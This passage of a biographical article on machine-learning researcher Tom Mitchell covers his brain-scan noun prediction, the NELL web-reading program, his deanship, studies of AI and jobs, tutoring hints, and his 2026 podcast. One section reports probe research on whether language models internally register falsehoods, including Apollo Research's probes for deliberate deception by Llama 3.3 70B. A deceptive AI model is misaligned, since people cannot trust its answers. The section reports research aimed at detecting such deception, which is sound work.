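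| The same, with the categories of both nouns also left out of training | 70% | 50% |
| The same as the first test, with both nouns from one category | 62% | 50% |
| Rank the right word among 1,001 candidates | 72nd percentile | 50th percentile |

Accuracy on the first test ranged from 68% to 85% across the nine people, above the 62% threshold for a statistically significant result in one person. It was generally lower for those who moved their heads more. The choice of verbs also affected accuracy. When the researchers replaced the 25 verbs with 115 random sets of common words, the average accuracy was 60% and the best set reached 68%.

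Some of the weights also matched earlier findings. For "eat", the model predicted activity in a region that other researchers had linked to taste, and for "run", in one linked to seeing bodies move. This supports the theory that the brain represents objects partly through sensing and acting. The model also predicted activity in frontal areas with no direct role in either, which suggests that the brain does not represent objects through sensing and acting alone.

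Some of the publicity went beyond these results. Sharon Begley's article was headlined *Mind Reading Another Step Closer*, and a press release from Carnegie Mellon University (2008) suggested that the work could ultimately lead to identifying thoughts from brain scans. But the 77% accuracy was for choosing between two known nouns, and most of the pairs were as different as celery and an aeroplane. With celery and corn, the model did only a little better than guessing. Given 1,001 candidates, it ranked about 280 wrong words above the right one on average. The method also relied on cooperative volunteers who kept still and thought about the same prepared properties six times, and each needed a separately trained model. The volunteers saw drawings as well as words, so some of the predicted activity may have come from the objects' appearance rather than the nouns' meaning. Yong (2008), in *Computer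 predicts brain activity associated with different objects*, was more cautious, calling the technique "far from perfect".

The method proved useful to other researchers. Just, Cherkassky and colleagues (2010), a group that included Mitchell, identified nouns from among 60 candidates using activity in just 16 brain locations. Anderson and colleagues (2016) extended the approach from single words to whole sentences. In machine learning, the same idea of using descriptions to recognize things absent from the training data is called zero-shot learning. Mitchell wrote an early paper on it in 2009 with Mark Palatucci, Dean Pomerleau and Geoffrey Hinton, with whom he had taught in 1986.

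### NELL

Mitchell's other project was the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), which started running on 12 January 2010. Each day it was supposed to extract more facts from the web and get better at extracting them. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes the first version. Its designers gave it 123 categories, such as cities and athletes, and 55 relations, such as which athlete plays for which team, with only 10 to 15 examples of each. NELL also had 500 million web pages and could search for more.

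A program with so few examples has to find more itself. From the cities it was given, it might learn that X in the phrase "mayor of X" is usually a city, use the phrase to find new cities, and then use those to find new phrases. But one wrong "city" can lead it to learn a bad phrase, which then brings in many more wrong cities. Researchers call this semantic drift.

NELL's main defence was to learn everything at once and make the parts check each other. The principle goes back to co-training, which Mitchell and Avrim Blum of CMU had introduced in 1998. In co-training, two classifiers use different evidence about the same thing, such as the words on a web page and the words in links to it, and each learns from cases that the other is confident about. NELL had four components:

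- One learned phrases such as "mayor of X" from ordinary sentences.
- Another learned to extract names from lists and tables on web pages.
- A third judged a name by its form. Names that end in "peak" are often mountains, for example.
- The last found rules among facts that NELL already had. If an athlete plays for a team and the team plays in a league, then the athlete probably plays in that league.

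Each component proposed candidate facts, and NELL promoted a candidate to a "belief" if one component gave it a probability above 0.9 or several proposed it with less confidence. The phrase component calculated its probability as 1 − 0.5ᶜ, where *c* is the number of learned phrases that had picked out the candidate. Three phrases give 0.875 and four give 0.9375, so a candidate needed four to be promoted on that evidence alone. Agreement between components is valuable if their mistakes are independent, because two components that are each wrong one time in ten will both be wrong only one time in a hundred.

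NELL's designers had also specified which categories could not overlap, so once the program had classified something as a city, it could not classify it as an athlete too. Every known city then served as a negative example for learning about athletes, without anyone having to label it. Relations were restricted by category as well, so a candidate for "plays for" needed an athlete and a team. A mistake in one place therefore often conflicted with something NELL had learned elsewhere, and the program could reject it.

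In its first 67 days NELL acquired 242,453 beliefs. Human judges checked a random sample of 100 from each third of the run and found that 90% were correct in the first, 71% in the second and 57% in the last, or 74% overall. Samples of this size can be off by up to ten percentage points, but the fall is much too large to be an accident. Part of the reason is that NELL found the easy facts first. Its errors also bred further errors, as in this case from Carlson and colleagues:

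1. NELL correctly believed that cookies are baked goods.
2. It found "cookies are enabled in" on web pages about browsers, and concluded that "X are enabled in" is a phrase about baked goods.
3. The phrase led it to "persistent cookies", a kind of file that websites store on a computer.
4. The component that judged names by their form approved, because the name ends in "cookies".
5. With two components in agreement, NELL accepted persistent cookies as a baked good.

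The components were not independent here, since the same word had caused both to make errors. This early version also never removed a belief once it had accepted it.

*Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2015) describes a much larger version of NELL that could also delete old beliefs. It had 280 categories, 327 relations, and more than 2,500 learning tasks joined by over a million constraints. By November 2014 it held about 89 million beliefs, though only 2 million of them with high confidence. The paper also extends the definition of learning from Mitchell's textbook. It defines a never-ending learning problem as a set of tasks, each with its own performance measure and type of experience, together with constraints that link their solutions.

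To test whether NELL was getting better at reading, the researchers ran ten versions from different points in its history on the same text. For each of 31 categories and relations, they took the ten new predictions in which NELL was most confident. The latest version got 85% of these right. This figure is not directly comparable with the 74% precision from 2010, which covers all the beliefs NELL had accepted rather than only its most confident predictions.

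Some of NELL's improvement came from human corrections. The earliest of the ten versions did better than several later ones, probably because people had been correcting NELL unusually often just before. Nearly a third of all the human feedback it had received came in that short period. By late 2014, people had flagged 85,088 errors.

Results also varied greatly between categories. Of NELL's thousand most confident predictions, well over 95% were right for rivers and body parts, but fewer than half for national capitals and for authors in machine learning. NELL had learned that some positions in sports end in "layer" (as "player" does), and then classified "defence layer" and "cloud layer" as positions too. In other categories it ran out of things to find. After collecting the common emotions, it added "incredible lightness" and "nonopprobriousness". It found most of the world's countries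 within a few hundred rounds of learning, but kept searching for a year without adding a useful new one, because it had no good way of monitoring its own progress.

Mitchell and colleagues saw a deeper problem behind such errors. A program that learns on its own can check whether its beliefs agree with each other and with what it reads, but not whether they are true. NELL's design relied on consistency as a guide to correctness. The researchers left open the question of when a learner that becomes more consistent also becomes more correct, although Mitchell, Blum and Emmanouil Platanios had begun to study how a program could estimate its accuracy from how often its own classifiers agree.

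The last published count of NELL's beliefs is 120 million, which Mitchell gave in slides from 2017 and again in *Never-ending learning* (2018), a longer account in *Communications of the ACM*. CMU does not seem to have announced an end to the project, and it's unclear when the program stopped running.

### Honours

CMU made Mitchell the E. Fredkin Professor of AI and Machine Learning in 1999. He was president of AAAI, the main American association for artificial intelligence, from 2001 to 2003, succeeding his former adviser Bruce Buchanan. AAAI gave him its Distinguished Service Award in 2007. He became a University Professor, CMU's highest faculty rank, in 2009. The National Academy of Engineering elected him a member in 2010, as did the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in 2016.

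## Interim dean, research on work and education, and present role, 2016 to 2026

After handing over the Machine Learning Department, Mitchell ran CMU's whole School of Computer Science for most of a year. He also co-chaired two national studies of how technology affects jobs. His research focused increasingly on software that teaches students and on large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind ChatGPT.

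### The interim deanship

CMU named Mitchell interim dean in October 2018 to replace Andrew Moore, who was leaving at the end of his term to head Google's Cloud AI work. The school's first-year class had grown from 139 students in 2014 to a record 211, Spice reported, and women had reached parity with men in the last three classes. *U.S. News and World Report* ranked the school first in the country for graduate study in AI, and joint first with three others for computer science overall. That autumn the school became the first US university to offer an undergraduate degree in AI.

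Mitchell served as interim dean while the university searched for a permanent dean. In May 2019 he announced that Martial Hebert, a computer vision researcher, would serve another five years as director of CMU's Robotics Institute (CMU Robotics Institute, 2019). Hebert had barely begun that term when the university made him dean in August. Spice (2019) reported in *Hebert Named Dean of Carnegie Mellon's Top-Ranked School of Computer Science* that the school had more than 270 faculty members and about 2,300 students. Mitchell returned to teaching and research. By then his title had changed from E. Fredkin University Professor to Founders University Professor.

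### What AI will do to jobs

Mitchell's main partner in his work on jobs was Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at MIT until he moved to Stanford in 2020. They co-chaired the US National Academies committee that published *Information Technology and the U.S. Workforce* in 2017. In *AI and the Future of Work with Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell* (Smith, 2024), an interview for Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, Brynjolfsson said that perhaps the report's most prominent conclusion was that the country was "flying blind" because nobody had good data on AI and its economic effects. The two men repeated the phrase in a 2017 article for *Nature*.

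Another of their papers, "What can machine learning do?", appeared in *Science* in December 2017. It set out eight criteria for judging whether a task suits machine learning. For instance, a suitable task has well-defined inputs and outputs, plenty of digital examples and clear feedback, and it tolerates some errors. It does not need physical dexterity, a detailed explanation of each decision, or long chains of reasoning that draw on common sense.

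In 2018 they and Daniel Rock, then a doctoral student at MIT, applied a scoring scheme based on these criteria to 18,156 tasks in a US government database of occupations. Most occupations included some tasks that suited machine learning, but very few consisted entirely of such tasks. They concluded that employers would usually have to redesign jobs to benefit from the technology, instead of simply replacing workers. The scores are now badly out of date, since AI systems can handle long chains of reasoning and explain their answers. But the idea of looking at tasks instead of whole jobs carried over into the second National Academies study.

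Congress asked for that study in a 2021 defence law, and Mitchell and Brynjolfsson again led the committee. When they started in 2022, Mitchell assumed that physical robots, such as self-driving vehicles and assembly-line machines, would be among the technologies that affected jobs most. Then ChatGPT came out, and the committee "had to go back to square one". Language models do knowledge work, so they affect different people. Mitchell also admitted that the 2017 report had been too optimistic about self-driving cars and had not predicted that people would be holding intelligent conversations with computers by 2024. He later told the news site Technical.ly, according to a Carnegie Mellon University summary, that white-collar jobs for college graduates might be the most vulnerable to AI.

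The committee released its report, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, in November 2024 (National Academies, 2025). It found that AI had barely affected overall productivity so far, but it expected significant effects within a decade. US economic growth could, by some estimates, rise from about 1.4% a year to 3%. The committee saw no guarantee that workers would share in the gains.

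It was more confident that jobs would change than that they would disappear. If demand for labour did fall, it thought lower pay more likely than fewer jobs. It described three possible futures:

- AI takes over more middle-skill work and raises demand for elite experts, which widens the gap between them.
- AI outperforms people at nearly everything, and human labour loses much of its value.
- AI helps people with less formal training to do work that now requires experts, and so creates new kinds of valuable work for them.

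The committee called the last of these "more speculative". It thought the second unlikely in the near future because of the limits of AI, slow growth in the working population, and the chance that new kinds of work would appear. History partly supports the third reason. More than 60% of American workers are in occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940, although the new jobs often went to different people from those who had lost the old ones. The argument from AI's limits is weaker now, because the committee had in mind models that made up answers and failed at reasoning, and models have improved greatly since 2024.

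The committee could not predict which capabilities would arrive when, what new work would follow, how much of it there would be, what it would pay or who would do it, so it recommended policies that would hold up under several outcomes, and much faster collection of data. By 2024 the government was funding detailed research on AI adoption at more than 800,000 firms, a large improvement on 2017. Mitchell also wanted private companies to share what they know about job openings, résumés and salaries, so that workers could see in real time which skills were gaining value and where to learn them. He has testified on AI to several congressional committees, according to his profile on The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public.

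### Choosing hints for a million students

Mitchell said in 2024 that he believed "this is the decade when AI can change education for the better". One of his reasons was that online platforms had by then taught millions of students, and a program could learn from all that teaching experience, which was more than anyone could get in a hundred years.

He tried this with Robin Schmucker, a CMU researcher, and the CK-12 Foundation, a non-profit that offers free online courses. In *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025) studied six of CK-12's science courses for middle and high schools. When a student gets a practice question wrong, the system offers one piece of help and asks the student to try again. The help might be a hint, a paragraph from the lesson, definitions of key words, the first letter of the answer, or the removal of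 one wrong option. Human experts had written several of these for most questions, but nobody knew which worked best.

Schmucker and colleagues treated each question as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown odds. The gambler has to try them all to find the best one, but every pull on a bad machine costs money. A bandit program usually shifts gradually towards whatever seems to be working, but the researchers separated trying the options from choosing among them. From August 2022 to May 2023, the system chose help at random more than 23.8 million times. The researchers then picked the best option for each question and tested their choices on new students.

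"Best" could mean two things. Help may get a student through the current question, or it may teach something useful for later ones. The researchers combined the two in a single score:

score = 0.4 × (second try correct) + 0.6 × (estimated ability over the whole session)

In one biology question about proteins in cell membranes, these two aims favoured different help.

| Help shown | Second try correct | Estimated ability | Score |
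|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | −0.17 | 0.03 |
| Hint: "mono-" means single or alone | 69% | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Hint: "integral" means essential | 26% | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Paragraph from the lesson | 77% | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Definitions of key words | 26% | −0.23 | −0.03 |

The paragraph got more students through the question, but those who saw the "mono-" hint did slightly better over the session, which gave the hint the higher combined score. Even with nearly a thousand students in each group, the difference in scores was well within the range of chance, because a student's performance over a session depends on many other things. When the data showed no clear winner on the combined score, the researchers chose the help that produced the most correct second tries, which here was the paragraph. The other hint and the definitions did no better than showing nothing, and the same was true of many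 of the experts' other suggestions.

In the live test, the system randomly assigned more than 166,000 practice sessions to use either the learned choices or randomly chosen help. A student completed a session by getting ten answers right.

| Course | Second try correct: random | Second try correct: learned | Sessions completed: random | Sessions completed: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 58.5% | 68.3% | 67.6% | 71.2% |
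| Life science | 55.9% | 64.2% | 60.8% | 65.1% |
| Physical science | 55.2% | 62.6% | 50.9% | 53.5% |
| Earth science | 59.3% | 65.8% | 44.1% | 47.6% |
| Chemistry | 54.7% | 59.2% | 58.1% | 60.4% |
| Physics | 52.8% | 56.8% | 47.5% | 48.6% |

Correct second tries rose by 4.0 to 9.8 percentage points. Completed sessions rose less, by 1.1 to 4.3 points, and the physics figure could easily be due to chance. These gains are over random help, which is a weak baseline because it includes all the bad hints. A fairer comparison is with a simple rule, such as always showing the paragraph. On past biology data, students got 61.5% of second tries right under the paragraph rule and 67.3% under the learned choices, so choosing help for each question seems worthwhile. The study did not test whether students remembered more weeks later, and most of the questions only asked them to recall facts.

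The researchers also expected that different students might need different help. They examined about 7,500 pieces of help, using records of each student's ability, speed and past results, and found only four for which choosing help for each student clearly beat giving everyone the same help. They concluded that writing better hints would probably achieve more than personalizing the existing ones. Their plan borrows from NELL, Mitchell's program that read the web continuously. A future tutor would find the questions where no help works, have generative AI write new help, and test it on students.

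### Can a classifier tell when a language model is wrong?

Language models often state falsehoods confidently. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria, a computer scientist at Ariel University in Israel, and Mitchell asked whether a model that does this still has some internal record that the statement is false.

They thought this was possible because a model writes one word at a time and cannot take a word back. For example, a model might start a sentence with "Pluto is the smallest" because Pluto used to be the smallest planet, but few true sentences begin that way. GPT-4 completed it by calling Pluto the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system, when it is the second largest. So a model could write a false sentence and still "know" that it is false.

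To test the idea, they assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They made most of the false ones by swapping entries in a table, such as by giving hydrogen the atomic number 34. They gave each sentence to a language model and recorded the 4,096 numbers, called activations, that one of its layers computed as it processed the sentence. They then trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict from those numbers whether the sentence was true.

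Azaria and Mitchell always tested the probe on a topic they had left out of its training data. Otherwise, it might have learned facts about a topic, such as cities, instead of a general sign of truth.

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on Meta's OPT-6.7b, average over six topics | 71% |
| Probe on Meta's Llama 2 7b, average over six topics | 83% |
| Asking OPT-6.7b directly, with a few examples | 54% |
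| Probe on sentences that OPT-6.7b wrote itself | 56% to 64% |
| The same, after adjusting the cut-off for "true" | 65% to 71% |

Guessing would score about 50%. The first two figures are slightly inflated because each comes from whichever of five layers did best on the test. Even so, the probe found something that direct questions did not reveal. It also did better than the probability the model assigned to a sentence, which depends heavily on length and wording. OPT-6.7b assigned "Humans don't need water" about 400,000 times the probability of a longer, true sentence about water being essential, but the probe gave the false sentence a 3% chance of being true and the true one 90%.

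The results were much weaker on sentences the model had generated itself, which are the most relevant to practical use. The probe labelled about 70% of these sentences true, although fewer than half were. Azaria and Mitchell suggested that it might be labelling any plausible sentence true.

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann developed this worry into a general objection in 2023, in "Still No Lie Detector for Language Models". They trained similar probes on the same kind of data and found that they did poorly on sentences containing "not". A probe trained on sentences like "Paris is in France" could succeed by detecting that Paris and France often occur together, but they also occur together in "Paris is not in France", which is false. More generally, many properties correlate with truth in any training set, such as being widely believed or often repeated, and high accuracy cannot show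 which of them a probe has found.

Later research has answered part of the objection. In 2024 Lennart Bürger and colleagues identified a signal for truth that holds for both affirmative and negated sentences, and used it to build a probe that works on both. In 2025 Yuntai Bao and colleagues found that not every model has a consistent signal, but that more capable models tend to have a stronger one. Also in 2025, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, trained probes to detect deliberate deception by a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. With the cut-off set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, their probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers, but they did not consider it reliable enough to serve as a defence.

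Honest mistakes are harder to detect. In a 2026 paper, Chi Seng Cheang and colleagues compared two kinds of false answer. When a model knows little about the subject and guesses, its activations look unusual and a probe can pick them out. When it draws on real associations with the subject but gets the answer wrong, the activations look the same as for a correct answer. They concluded that the internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, not whether the answer is true. If they are right, the title of the 2023 paper fits lying better than the confident errors that Azaria and Mitchell set out to catch. Researchers are still working on the problem, and *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, from October 2026, cites the 2023 paper.

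### The 2026 lecture and podcast

In February 2026 Mitchell gave a lecture at CMU on 75 years of machine learning. It became the first episode of his podcast, *Machine Learning: How Did We Get Here?*, in which he interviews people who built the field.

Mitchell introduced the episode by explaining modern AI in one sentence. He said that people spent fifty years trying to write intelligent programs by hand, then discovered about a decade ago that training them was much easier and more successful. His own examples show that some researchers found this out earlier. In the 1980s, while other researchers were still writing driving programs by hand, Dean Pomerleau, then a doctoral student at CMU, trained a neural network to steer a car by watching a person drive. It could learn a road in about five minutes, and it later drove most of the way from Pittsburgh to Erie, about a hundred miles.

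Mitchell thinks the field often takes too long to accept such results. He said that established researchers were slower than necessary to see the benefits of each new paradigm, and that "the most guilty people are the senior researchers", who he suggested have the most to lose. His main example is neural networks, which most of the field had scoffed at for decades. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students entered the only neural network in a competition to identify objects in photographs. Its error rate was about 15%, when the best existing systems were stuck at around 25%.

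Later events don't entirely fit Mitchell's complaint. Hinton told him that two of the strongest critics, the senior vision researchers Jitendra Malik and Andrew Zisserman, looked at the results and conceded. Within about a year, Zisserman's group was building better networks than Hinton's. Hinton added that this "never happens in science", so he may well agree with Mitchell about the usual pattern.

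In *Demystifying Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell* (Smith, 2026), Mitchell said that researchers with a record of success probably deserve a little more attention than others, but that newcomers would be unwise to treat their suggestions as gospel. He thinks evidence about which methods work decides where the field goes in the long run, though reputation and persuasion strongly influence what people work on in the short run.

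His last lesson in the lecture was that "the philosophers were actually right". Today's systems still need an inductive bias, as Hume's argument implies, and Mitchell said nobody has a rational justification for why they generalize as well as they do. Valiant's guarantees do not provide one, because they assume that the future will be like the past, which Hume thought nobody could prove. Mitchell expects that anyone who worked out which assumptions learning programs make, and when those assumptions hold, could design better algorithms.

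The transcripts contain misheard names. In the lecture, the "metaphor program" is Meta-DENDRAL, "Donald Mickey" is Donald Michie, "Robert Shapiro" is Robert Schapire, "Daphne Kohler" is Daphne Koller, "Andy Barta" is Andrew Barto, "Hymie" is Jaime Carbonell and "Wayne Hall" is Wean Hall. The podcast's producer is Matty Smith, not "Maddie". In the interview, "Kai-Fu Li" is Kai-Fu Lee, who changed the direction of speech recognition as a doctoral student.

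### Posts in 2026

Mitchell remains Founders University Professor at Carnegie Mellon University, which lists him in the Machine Learning Department and also under computational biology, the Language Technologies Institute and the Robotics Institute. The university's longer profile lists him as chair of a Generative AI Task Force, but parts of that page are clearly out of date, since it still describes brain imaging and office software assistants as his current research.

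He is a Digital Fellow at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which also lists him as visiting faculty. The lab produces his podcast and names him as host on its *Machine Learning* page. Megagon Labs, an AI research laboratory owned by the Japanese company Recruit, still listed him as a research fellow and adviser in April 2026.
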